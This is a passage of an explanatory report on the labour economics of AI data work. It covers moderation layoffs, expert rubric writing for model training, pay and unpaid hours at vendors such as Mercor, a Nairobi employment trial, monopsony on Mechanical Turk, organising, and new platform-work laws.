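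Most of the jobs at risk were in trust and safety, the division that writes and enforces the platform's rules, but some were in AI data services. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) records that the company cited AI and automation among its reasons. But the union's open letter, which Israel quotes, listed people who write the rules, experts in local languages, and specialists in child abuse and violent extremism among those who would go. One would expect a company to keep these people if software were taking only the routine work.

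RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) adds 720 jobs at risk at a Dublin contractor that does both content moderation and AI training.

| Announced | Employer and place | Jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | TikTok, Netherlands | 300 | Israel, Eurofound |
| 2025 | TikTok, Germany | 150 | Israel, Eurofound |
| August 2025 | TikTok, London | 300 to more than 400 | Israel, GMX |
| July 2026 | TikTok, Dublin | 667 at risk, about 300 lost overall | Israel, The Irish Times |
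| By July 2026 | Contractor, Dublin | 720 at risk | RMIT |

TikTok cut trust and safety jobs in Singapore for the second year running but did not answer questions about how many, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026).

These numbers overstate what AI has replaced, because TikTok moved some of the work to cheaper countries. More than 1,000 Kenyan annotators also lost their jobs in February 2026 when Meta ended a contract, but this may have had nothing to do with automation, and RMIT does not give AI as the reason.

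Meta's own plans are more clearly about AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta plans to rely less on outside moderators, including those from companies such as Accenture. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta aims to automate 90 per cent of reviews by the end of the year, but only for some types of content. The Financial Times expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta says its aim is better moderation.

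Meta has kept people for high-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. It wants AI to handle repetitive reviews of graphic content, which should spare some moderators the worst material. It also wants AI to handle drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their methods. This second use is a problem for the last-mile argument that companies need people for unfamiliar cases.

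### Will new tasks last as long as old ones?

TikTok's plan for Dublin included about one new post for every two at risk, so automating old tasks can coincide with creating new ones. Gray and Suri would expect this, but it is also consistent with the takeover view if each new task lasts less time than the one before. For example, if the first task lasted eight years and each later task lasted half as long as the one before, even an endless series of tasks, done one at a time, would provide no more than 16 years of work.

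In practice many tasks run at once, and if conditions are steady the size of the workforce depends on three numbers:

people employed = new tasks per year × people per task × years each task lasts

If companies create ten new tasks a year and each employs 500 people for four years, the industry employs 20,000 people at any time. If each task lasts only one year, employment falls to 5,000, unless companies create 40 new tasks a year. Employment then stays at 20,000, but everyone has to find a new project every year. Shorter tasks could therefore make the work less secure without reducing the amount of it.

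A general model that can do an old task often has a head start on a similar new one, which would shorten the time that people are needed for the new task. But models tend to take over the easiest tasks first, and the harder ones left to people may last longer. The Dublin cuts, which included jobs in AI data services and AI training, offer some support for the view that new tasks will be shorter-lived, but they are too few to establish a trend.

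To settle the matter, researchers would need yearly records of the hours people worked on many kinds of task, such as drawing boxes around cars or comparing chatbot answers. The records for each task would have to run from the first paid job until hours fell to, say, a tenth of their peak. Researchers would also need to know why the hours fell, because a project that moves from London to a cheaper city looks like automation in London's figures.

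A simple average of these lifetimes would be misleading because recent tasks that have already finished will always look short-lived. A task that began in 2024, for example, can't have lasted more than three years by the end of 2026. Researchers can avoid this by comparing tasks at the same age, for instance by comparing the share of 2016 tasks that ended within two years with the share of 2024 tasks that did. If the share has risen, and neither the number nor the size of new tasks has grown enough to compensate, the takeover view is right about the amount of work.

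Vendors and developers hold most of this information. Amazon's Mechanical Turk records, which cover 21 years of tasks, would be a good place to start. The platform's former users can see their own transaction histories until 28 January 2027.

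## The view that the work is becoming skilled and better paid

In August 2026, the month Amazon announced the end of Mechanical Turk, OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026) offered American lawyers $140 to $400 an hour to invent realistic scenarios and review AI models' answers to civil rights questions. Applicants needed a current licence to practise.

People who believe that data work is becoming a skilled job would expect both events. Once models can label photographs, developers have little reason to pay people to do it. Models still make mistakes in law, medicine and screenwriting that only someone with experience in the field is likely to notice, so developers hire lawyers, doctors and screenwriters. Developers have to pay them more than most annotators because they have better alternatives, and a lawyer who can charge clients hundreds of dollars an hour is unlikely to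 train a model for $15.

Some of the tasks have become more demanding. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), the English original of the magazine feature about Katya, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. In one type of project, a team of consultants, bankers or lawyers invents a company, such as a mining firm considering building data centres, and writes a hundred or more emails, forecasts and meeting notes for it. Another team then uses these documents to set office tasks that the model can't do.

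### From an expert's judgement to a training signal

Much of this work produces rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking answers to a particular request. In RLHF, a rater picks the better of two answers, and the reward model has to infer what made it better. With a rubric, an expert writes the reasons down. A typical procedure looks like this:

1. The expert writes a request that a real user might make. Developers often want only requests that their current model gets wrong, which workers call "stumpers".
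2. The expert writes an ideal answer.
3. The expert turns the qualities of that answer into criteria. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) gives four rules for this: each criterion should have a yes-or-no answer, measure one thing, overlap with no other criterion and fit the particular request.
4. The expert gives each criterion a number of points. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of test questions about pancreatic cancer, the maximum is ten. Criteria can also carry negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, so that an answer loses marks for a serious fault.
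5. The expert tries the rubric on sample answers and rewrites any criterion that is unclear. Other workers review the result.
6. The model in training answers the request several times. A second model, the judge, marks each answer against the rubric, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

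reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here w is the number of points for a criterion, and s is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Engineers often divide the total by the highest possible score.

Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that their landlord wants to evict them. In this invented example, a lawyer has written four criteria and the judge has marked two answers:

| The answer… | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
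|---|---|---|---|
| asks which state the tenant lives in | 10 | yes | yes |
| tells the tenant to reply to court papers before the deadline | 6 | no | yes |
| suggests contacting a legal aid office | 4 | yes | yes |
| advises the tenant to stop paying rent | −6 | no | yes |
| Total, out of 20 | | 14 | 14 |

Both answers earn 0.7, although answer B could lead to the tenant losing their home. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of adding up points, since very different answers can get the same reward. A lawyer who foresaw answer B could raise the penalty to 10 points, which would cut its score to 0.5. Anticipating such cases is a large part of what the developer pays the lawyer to do.

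*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on 402 requests, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 requests. Its average score rose from 0.774 on the first pass through the data to 0.825 on the third, then fell.

The judge made about 95,000 yes-or-no decisions in that run for about $12. A person taking ten seconds over each would have needed 264 hours, or almost $4,000 in pay at $15 an hour. This supports the view that the work is becoming more skilled, because experts write the criteria and a model does the routine marking.

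It also makes the experts the main expense. If each of the 402 rubrics took someone three hours at $45 an hour, writing them would cost about $54,000. Marshall's point about small costs works against the experts here, because anyone trying to save money will look at their pay first.

Researchers have already tried to do without human rubric writers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each request in medicine and science, because human-written rubrics were scarce and expensive. The models worked from existing reference answers, so they still relied on knowledge someone had supplied. Shan and Shao describe newer systems that revise their own criteria as the model improves, and warn that the criteria can drift.

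Experts can also run out of things to teach. A linguist told Dzieza that he had written three or four rubrics a week for a year. Then, in late 2025, the model began to find the right papers on even the most obscure theories and languages, and he was lucky to finish one rubric a week. The project ended, and five months later he still had no work.

### What different tasks pay

Recruiters tend to advertise the highest rate, which few people may receive. The figures below come from job offers and journalists' reports, and most are advertised rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* is an offer from the vendor Mercor, and the North Carolina Bar Association's job board carried an offer of work for lawyers, paid by the task. Prolific, a British platform, was recruiting people for general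 AI tasks. Futurism reports on Jen, who had a PhD and was relying on food stamps when she found a project at Mercor.

| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyer, reviewing answers and writing scenarios | $140–$400 | OpenTrain AI |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyer, comparing models' answers | about $90 expected | North Carolina Bar Association |
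| Geophysicist, designing and reviewing tests | $80–$90 | AITraining.jobs |
| "Philosophy intelligence analyst" | $55 | Futurism |
| General training and rating | up to $25 | Prolific |
| Tagging Instagram videos, late 2025 | $21, then $16 | Dzieza |

The lawyers' top rate is 25 times the lowest rate in the table. The lowest rates are close to the $15 median in the 2025 survey of American data workers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour of data work as another contractor earned in a week.

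Average pay can therefore be misleading. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30 per cent of Prolific's participants. On a hypothetical platform where experts earn $90 an hour and everyone else earns $15, average pay rises from $22.50 to $37.50 if the experts' share of hours grows from 10 to 30 per cent, although nobody has had a raise. Even if everyone else's pay also falls to $12, the average still rises to $35.40.

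To show that data workers are becoming better paid, researchers would need to follow the same people, or at least the same tasks, over several years. Most of the Mercor workers who have described changes in their pay say it fell.

### Katya's projects at Mercor

Mercor began in 2023 as a service that used AI interviews to match engineers with technology companies. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it switched to supplying them, and by 2025 it was worth $10 billion. Workers who joined early told Dzieza that it treated them well, paying more than its rivals and giving them human supervisors who could answer questions.

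Katya, who had lost her marketing work, answered an advertisement for copywriting jobs that paid at least $45 an hour. An AI interviewer named Melvin asked about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a contract that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined hundreds of people writing requests, ideal answers and rubrics, and she enjoyed the work.

Mercor paused the project two days after Katya started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been planning to use the money for the first and last months' rent on an apartment.

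The next offer came at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. This time she rated conversations between chatbots and people who seemed to be practising English. Tasks arrived in bursts, and workers dropped whatever they were doing to claim some before they ran out. A later project was almost the same as her first but paid $8 an hour less. It also required her to write requests that the model would fail to answer properly, with no extra time.

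Jen's project, which paid $55 an hour, ended after two weeks. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said demands had grown while time limits and pay had shrunk.

People in the industry gave him an explanation that doesn't involve malice. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which hires chemists. When they finish a batch, the work stops while the developer tests whether the data helped. The developer may then want something slightly different that takes longer to produce. The vendor's price is now too low, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster. Or the developer may have enough data, and the project ends.

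Developers save money by buying data only when they need it, and vendors avoid paying idle staff by hiring contractors. Workers bear most of the risk, and a high hourly rate compensates them for it only if they get enough hours.

### A pay cut and the company's reply

Mercor's largest reported pay cut affected a project for Meta called Musen, in which people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reported that more than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak. In November 2025, Mercor ended Musen because of "scope changes", although workers had expected it to last until the end of the year. It then invited them to join a project called Nova at $16 an hour, 24 per cent less. Business Insider called the new project similar, while Dzieza reported that workers found the job was exactly the same.

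A Mercor spokesperson told Business Insider that the publication's information was "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong. The company later told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. This reasonably answers complaints about sudden endings but does not explain why the same work should pay less. The cut seems well established, since both reports give the same two rates and Business Insider saw an email about the change.

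The workers who talk to reporters may be unhappier than most. Dzieza also met a playwright who earned $10,000 a month, and Futurism mentions a video editor who had been working for Mercor for six months. Without a random sample of Mercor's contractors, nobody can tell whether Katya or the playwright is more typical.

### What a posted rate is worth

Posted rates count only paid hours, and a worker may spend time on applications, interviews and tests before the first one. Even qualified lawyers must take a 10-to-15-minute test before joining Prolific's *Legal Professionals* projects. Katya applied for dozens of jobs at Mercor and got three, which Dzieza says is common. Because AI conducts the interviews, Mercor has little reason to limit how many people it interviews.

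Workers also work unpaid after they start. Chris, who used to write for reality television, turned off Mercor's monitoring software while he read instructions, so that he would appear to work faster. If he passed the time limit for a task, he stopped the clock and kept working without pay. A retail expert's limit fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. Someone who still needs five hours but reports only three and a half loses 30 per cent of their hourly pay.

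The real rate is

real hourly pay = posted rate × paid hours ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A worker accepts a project at $45 an hour after spending 12 unpaid hours on applications and tests, including those for jobs they didn't get. The project provides four paid hours a day, five days a week. Each paid hour comes with 15 unpaid minutes of waiting or finishing late.

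| The project lasts | Paid hours | Unpaid hours | Earnings | Real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 8 | 14 | $360 | $16.36 |
| Two weeks | 40 | 22 | $1,800 | $29.03 |
| Ten weeks | 200 | 62 | $9,000 | $34.35 |

An $8 pay cut would reduce the last figure to $28.24. A lawyer on $400 an hour whose project ended after two days would still average about $145 an hour, while someone on $16 would average less than $13 even on a ten-week project. Experts at the top of the market are well paid by almost any calculation. For writers and others in the middle, the length of the project can matter more than the rate.

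It is debatable whether waiting should count as work. Katya could eat dinner while she waited, but she couldn't take a job with fixed hours. The example also leaves out sick pay, holidays and health insurance, which contractors have to cover themselves.

Mercor's total spending suggests that its typical contractor earns a modest amount. Moneywise, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company pays contractors more than $2 million a day, and Mercor has said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If both figures describe the same period and Mercor pays that much seven days a week, contractors average about $470 a week, which is just over five hours' work at $90 an hour. Some may want only a few hours alongside another job, but others, like Chris, have no other income.

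### A trial of data jobs in Nairobi

Data work that pays little by American standards can be better than other local jobs. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) tested this with a randomised trial in *Evaluating Sama’s Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*. Sama, an outsourcing firm, ran a free ten-day course in digital skills for young people from low-income areas and hired some of the graduates to tag images and classify data in its office.

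The researchers randomly divided 1,115 eligible applicants into three groups:

- 281 people did not get a place on the course.
- 286 people could take the course but knew that Sama would not consider them for a job.
- 548 people could take the course and then apply to Sama, with a referral but no guarantee of a job.

People were assigned to the groups at random, so later differences between the groups probably came from the programmes and not from ambition or ability. This is a much stronger design than a survey of current workers.

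After about two and a half years, people in the job group earned 37 per cent more than those who had missed out on the course. The gain was 60 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. The job group also worked 22 per cent more hours a week, and its unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Only about half of the group ever worked at Sama, so the benefit to those who did was probably larger.

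Longer hours account for much of the gain. If earnings rose by 37 per cent and hours by 22 per cent, earnings per hour rose by only about 12 per cent. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but it suggests that Sama helped mainly by giving people steady work. Sixty per cent of the applicants had been unemployed at the start.

The course did little without the job. After 16 months, people who had only the course earned slightly less than those without it, possibly because they were holding out for digital jobs. The men's earnings later recovered, but the women still earned less at the end of the study. The benefit in this case clearly came from the job, though ten days of training is a weak test of whether skills raise pay.

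Sama's entry-level workers received an average of $301 a month, including benefits, for about 22 nine-hour shifts. That is about $1.52 an hour, or two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. The job paid well compared with the local minimum wage but very badly in absolute terms.

The trial has some weaknesses. Sama was a partner in the study, and all the participants had applied to its course. At the 16-month survey, the response rate in the job group was 30 per cent lower, because many people were at work when the interviewers called. For the final survey, interviewers also called in the evenings, which largely fixed this. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya introduced COVID-19 restrictions, when Sama's staff could work from home and other people's incomes fell. Leaving out those interviews reduced the difference in hours but had little effect on the other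 main results.

The results also come from an unusually good employer. Sama's workers had an office, health care, a pension and an average of 25 months in the job, while a Remotasks annotator in the same city had none of these assurances. The trial ended before ChatGPT was released and covered image tagging and similar work, so it provides little evidence about people who moderate violent material. It compared Sama's jobs with whatever else young people in Nairobi could find, so it doesn't show how much more clients such as Google and Walmart could have paid for the same work.

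## The view that bargaining power and law set the pay

In 2023, Americans who were training Google's AI model through the vendor Appen won a rise from $10 an hour to $14.50. Silva reports that they got it by complaining and organising, with support from the Alphabet Workers Union. Their pay rose by 45 per cent, and the usefulness of their judgement to Google is very unlikely to have risen as much at the same time.

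On this view, technology explains why a company needs people to judge a model's answers, but not how much it pays them or whether it admits they exist. Suppose an annotator's work is worth $10 an hour to a developer, and the annotator's next best job pays $2. Any rate in between leaves both better off than no deal. If many developers compete for annotators, pay will move towards $10. If annotators have no other developer to work for, it will stay near $2, and a union or a legal minimum could raise it without making the work unprofitable.

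Silva also cites a worldwide survey of crowdworkers by Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin. Workers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions, even when they did the same tasks for the same client at least as well as workers in richer countries. This fits the idea that pay depends on what other work people can get, although a shortage of other local jobs could produce the same gap without any unfair contract. The gap alone doesn't show whether employers have unusual power over pay, but economists have measured employers' power on one platform.

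### Measuring employers' power on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk looked like a competitive market because thousands of customers, called requesters, posted tasks on one website, and workers could leave a bad task with a click. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues tested this in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018) by estimating the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when a requester pays one per cent more. In a perfectly competitive market this elasticity would be enormous, because a requester who paid slightly less than the going rate would find no workers.

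They first collected records of about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017, and measured how long each took to disappear from the site. If workers respond to pay, better-paid batches should disappear faster. A simple comparison would mislead, since a task may pay more because it is longer or duller. The researchers therefore trained software to predict each batch's pay and duration from its title, description, size and other details. Batches that paid more than predicted also disappeared faster than predicted, but only slightly. One per cent more pay shortened the wait by about 0.08 per cent.

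Dube and colleagues also re-analysed five experiments in which researchers had varied pay at random. Two of them asked people to judge whether a product review was positive or negative, or to think of uses for a brick:

| Task | Pay | People offered it | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a review | 3 cents | 600 | 60% |
| | 4 cents | 600 | 59% |
| | 5 cents | 600 | 62% |
| Uses for a brick | nothing | 131 | 52% |
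| | 5 cents | 89 | 58% |
| | 25 cents | 118 | 69% |

A two-thirds increase in pay for judging a review attracted about 4 per cent more people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across all five experiments, the average elasticity was 0.14.

A low elasticity makes it expensive for a requester to attract more workers by raising pay. Suppose 1,000 people will do a task for 10 cents each, and the elasticity is 0.1. Raising the pay to 11 cents attracts only ten more people, but the requester must pay everyone the extra cent. The total cost rises from $100 to $111.10, so each of the ten additional answers costs $1.11. A requester who cares only about profit will keep paying 10 cents unless an additional answer is worth more than $1.11.

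In the simplest version of the theory, the share of their work's value that workers receive is

share = s / (1 + s)

where s is the elasticity of labour supply. At 0.14 the share is about 12 per cent. Dube and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which separates attracting workers from keeping them, and conclude that workers received less than 20 per cent of the value they produced.

This figure assumes that requesters used all their power, and nobody observed what the answers were worth to them. The experiments involved tiny sums and short tasks. In three of them, the participants had already said they wanted to hear about more work, so they may have been less choosy than most. A requester who always paid badly might lose more workers over several years than these short tests could detect, especially once workers could warn each other on Turkopticon. The true share could well be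 higher than 20 per cent, but the methods agree closely enough to make a competitive market very unlikely.

Dube and colleagues suspect that the site's design was partly responsible. The site showed the reward for each task but not how long the task took, so workers couldn't sort tasks by hourly pay. They also had to guess whether a requester would approve the work. Amazon could have published estimated times, but it had little reason to if requesters were more willing than workers to leave the platform.

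When an employer has monopsony power, a minimum wage can raise both pay and employment, contrary to the usual argument. The vendor in the earlier example employed ten people at $3 an hour and would not pay everyone $3.10 to get an eleventh. If the law sets a minimum of $3.10, the vendor must pay the first ten that rate anyway. Hiring the eleventh then adds only $3.10 an hour in wages and brings in $4, so the vendor hires them. A minimum above $4 would make the eleventh job unprofitable again.

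### Thirty annotators in Latin America

The evidence from newer platforms is much thinner. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America between May and August 2025. They worked for companies such as Remotasks, Outlier, Appen and Telus. Half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently, and 71.4 per cent had at least two jobs. The women most often complained about low pay and a lack of benefits, followed by a shortage of tasks.

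Mushro also describes María, a mother of two in Caracas who logs on to Remotasks at 4 a.m. If she is 15 minutes late, other people may have taken all the tasks. She may then spend the day checking for new ones between caring for her child and her own mother, so she has little of the flexibility that annotation companies advertise.

The percentages are too uncertain to describe annotators in general. Even in a random sample of 30 people, a result of 50 per cent would be compatible with a true figure from about a third to two thirds. This sample wasn't random, since Mushro recruited through online groups and asked participants to pass the survey on. Some questions must have had fewer than 30 answers, because no whole number of people out of 30 gives 71.4 per cent. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a data-labelling company.

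Mushro interprets the answers as a sign of monopsony power, but the survey didn't test how workers respond to different rates. It does suggest that workers can earn less than the posted rate when platforms reject their work. For example, if a platform posts a rate of $5 an hour but rejects half the work, it pays $2.50 an hour.

### Contract terms that weaken workers

Confidentiality rules make it harder for workers to compare pay, but they can be a condition of doing business. Amazon recommends data-labelling vendors to customers of its cloud marketplace. Silva found that Amazon checks these vendors' security and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but found no indication that it checks working conditions.

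Other terms let the company change the deal on its own. When Mercor ended its Musen project and offered a similar one for $5 an hour less, workers could accept or leave. Clients can also reject finished work without paying for it, as they could on Mechanical Turk.

Going to court over such treatment is difficult for one person. Oskarina Fuentes, the annotator in Colombia who said a platform owed her $900, could easily spend more than that on a lawyer. A thousand people with the same complaint could together claim $900,000 and share the legal costs. Silva cites a 2024 investigation by Intercept Brasil, which found that a platform used by Google made workers waive the right to collective legal action. Workers under such a waiver keep their individual claims, but small claims are not worth the cost of pursuing alone.

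Clients can also limit where people work next. In Dublin, Meta bars anyone who leaves one of its contractors from working on its projects at another contractor for six months. The Irish Times' *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform* (2026) reports that some workers lost job offers because of the policy. Industry sources told the newspaper that such policies are standard and that people can still work on other companies' projects. The union replied that much of the available work is for Meta. If so, the policy removes the competition between vendors that would otherwise push pay up.

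Vendors often have little bargaining power themselves. Silva found that a single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, while Amazon appears to use 18 vendors and Google and Microsoft 15 each. A vendor that raises pay, and therefore its prices, may lose the contract to one that doesn't. Fairwork assessed four of the 30 vendors in Silva's research and gave each less than 5 out of 10. Only two guaranteed the local minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' right to organise. Scale AI called parts of the assessment too subjective, and Appen said it had since introduced rates that at least match local minimum wages.

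### Labelling in prison

Prisoners have fewer alternatives than others who do this work. In 2023, Morgan Meaker reported in *Wired* that women in a prison in Hämeenlinna, Finland, were labelling text for Metroc, a start-up with a search engine for construction projects. They earned €1.54 an hour for reading short passages about property and answering questions about them.

Metroc needed people who could read Finnish, and few people outside Finland can, so it could not simply send the task to Nairobi or Manila. People in Finland who could take ordinary jobs would be unlikely to do it for €1.54. The low pay therefore had more to do with the workers' legal position than with the difficulty of the task.

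Nobody imprisoned these women to get labels, which is an important difference from slavery. The prison service also saw the work as preparation for jobs that require digital skills. But even a prisoner who is free to refuse a task can't take a better-paid job outside, so she barely has the outside option that workers have in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coercion. The case is small and is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

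### Organising in Nairobi, the United States and Dublin

Michael Geoffrey Asia used to spend eight hours a day in Kenya labelling pornography frame by frame. He then did a second job, sending sexual messages to lonely people while posing as various characters. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, as Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*.

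The association wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. At one of its largest events, held in a Nairobi park in February 2026, it signed up new members and helped them tell their stories. Organising is still at an early stage, and people who work at home for several platforms will probably find it harder to bargain than people who share an employer.

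Speaking up can also be risky. Silva cites reports from September 2025 that the vendor GlobalLogic dismissed workers improving Google's Gemini models after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. *Wired* reported more than 200 dismissals. The timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it, because vendors also dismiss people when a client needs less work.

The workers at Covalen in Dublin, who moderate content and train AI for Meta, had the advantage of being employees in a country where they could legally strike. Covalen announced 420 job losses in November 2025. Members of the Communications Workers' Union went on strike on 6 January 2026 over redundancy pay and collective bargaining. The union's *CWU Press Release* (2026) announced two more strike days, on 15 and 16 January, and listed union recognition among the demands.

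About 300 people eventually lost their jobs, according to RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin* (2026). The strikes can't have caused most of the reduction in job losses, because The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026) reported on the first day of the strike that Covalen had already moved about 100 people to other work.

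In April 2026 Covalen put another 720 jobs at risk, and its workers voted for more strikes. The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike after 720 workers on Meta projects told* reports that the union had more than 300 members at Covalen, while Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) reports that the company had about 2,000 employees in Dublin.

Covalen offered only the redundancy pay required by law, which about 400 of the workers could not claim because they had worked there for less than two years. Of these, 58 were only a few weeks short. When Meta cut jobs at its own Irish offices in May, it offered staff at least 16 weeks' pay. For someone earning €32,000, which the union gives as the average salary for AI workers at outsourcing firms, 16 weeks' pay would be about €9,800.

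By late May Covalen had not improved its offer. It had refused to take the dispute to the state's mediation service or the Labour Court, saying it preferred to deal with employees directly. A strike pressures an employer by withholding work, so it has much less force when the client already plans to buy less of that work. Other outsourcing firms in Ireland, including Accenture, had paid more than the legal minimum, so Covalen's terms were a choice, not a necessary result of automation.

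### Who the new laws cover

The European Union's Platform Work Directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Thoughts of European's blog post *Zero for 27* (2026) calls this presumption the directive's centrepiece. The directive also gives workers the right to have a person review important automated decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

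Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by the day before the deadline. Haász (2026) adds Lithuania in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. In the other 23 countries, a worker generally can't use the directive against a private company until a national law exists.

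The directive covers platform work done inside the EU, including online work, so an annotator in Lisbon can benefit even if the platform is American, but one in Nairobi cannot. Covalen's staff gain nothing from the presumption of employment, because they already have employment contracts.

A global treaty goes further on paper. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted Convention 193 on platform work on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8. The treaty covers data labelling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), countries must protect the right of all platform workers, employed or self-employed, to organise and bargain collectively. Workers can ask for a written explanation when an automated decision harms their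 access to work, and for a review if a platform closes their account or withholds their pay.

The treaty is weaker on wages. Platforms must pay employees at least the minimum wage, but governments only have to consider extending this to the self-employed, who include many annotators. The treaty also defines a platform as a business that organises work through automated decision-making, so an outsourcing office where managers assign tasks may not be covered. It binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, in June 2027 at the earliest.

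The Kenyan court cases concern a much smaller group. More than 180 people who had moderated Facebook through Sama in Nairobi sued Meta and its contractors in 2023. They said they had lost their jobs for trying to organise, and that Meta's next contractor, Majorel, had refused to hire them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the case to go ahead. The ruling matters to other outsourced workers because it rejected the idea that a foreign client is automatically outside the courts' authority. It did not decide whether Meta was the moderators' employer or owed them anything.

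An annotator who works from home in Kenya for a foreign platform thus falls outside both the directive and the moderators' case. The treaty would help only if Kenya ratified it, and even then a self-employed annotator would have no guaranteed minimum wage. Britain's Trade Boards Act of 1909 was stronger because its minimum rates also covered people working at home.

### Would better pay cost people their jobs?

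The Appen workers who won $14.50 an hour lost it a year later, when Google ended the contract that had provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. This looks like evidence that higher pay drives work away, though one case can't show how much the pay rise mattered alongside Google's other reasons. It is not evidence of automation, because Google planned to give the work to other people.

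A Spanish case raises the same suspicion. Telus dismissed 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after its moderation contract with Meta ended. More than half of them had started legal action over pay they said depended on their language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). In September 2026 a small union, FIST, asked a court to cancel the dismissals, arguing that they were retaliation. But the larger unions had agreed to the redundancy terms, and Meta was also reducing its use of contractors in places where workers had made no such claims.

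Better pay probably speeds up automation less than people fear. If the cost of using a model falls 13-fold a year, as in Roodman and Bye's estimate, a 45 per cent pay rise means the model becomes cheaper than a person less than two months earlier than it otherwise would. At 3.2-fold a year, the slowest rate mentioned earlier, the difference is about four months. High pay may also encourage companies to develop the technology, as Allen argued about the power loom, but AI developers would be improving general-purpose models whatever annotators earned.

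Moving the work is easier, and the pay gaps between countries are much larger than 45 per cent. After the lawsuits in Kenya, journalists found people moderating Meta's content at a Majorel office in Ghana. Workers are better protected from having their jobs moved if the task requires a local language or licence, as American lawyers' work does.

A client could remove the incentive to move work to cheaper countries by setting one minimum rate for all its vendors, such as Anthropic's $16 an hour. But a company that has to pay the same everywhere has less reason to hire in poorer countries. Sama's recruits in the Nairobi trial earned about $1.52 an hour and were still better off than similar people without the job. A minimum based on local wages would keep that advantage, but clients could still leave for a cheaper country whenever workers won higher pay.

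## Whether the number of low-paid workers is growing

Any count of low-paid data workers depends on which local or foreign wage their pay is compared with. The definition of a worker affects the published figures even more.

### The global estimates

The largest estimates come from the World Bank and include many people who are not data workers. Its 2023 report *Working Without Borders* estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work, meaning they found and completed paid tasks over the internet. The lower estimate covers registered workers and is based on platforms' websites and traffic. The higher estimate comes from a survey in 17 countries and includes people with a small side job. Only 132.5 million of the people in the higher estimate were what the World Bank calls main gig workers, who worked at least ten hours a week and earned a substantial part of their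 income this way.

Both totals include programmers, designers, translators and sales staff. A follow-up note, the World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, puts the number of people doing microwork, or small online tasks, at almost 156 million. Microwork is closer to data work, but the note links its growth to social media marketing as well as AI.

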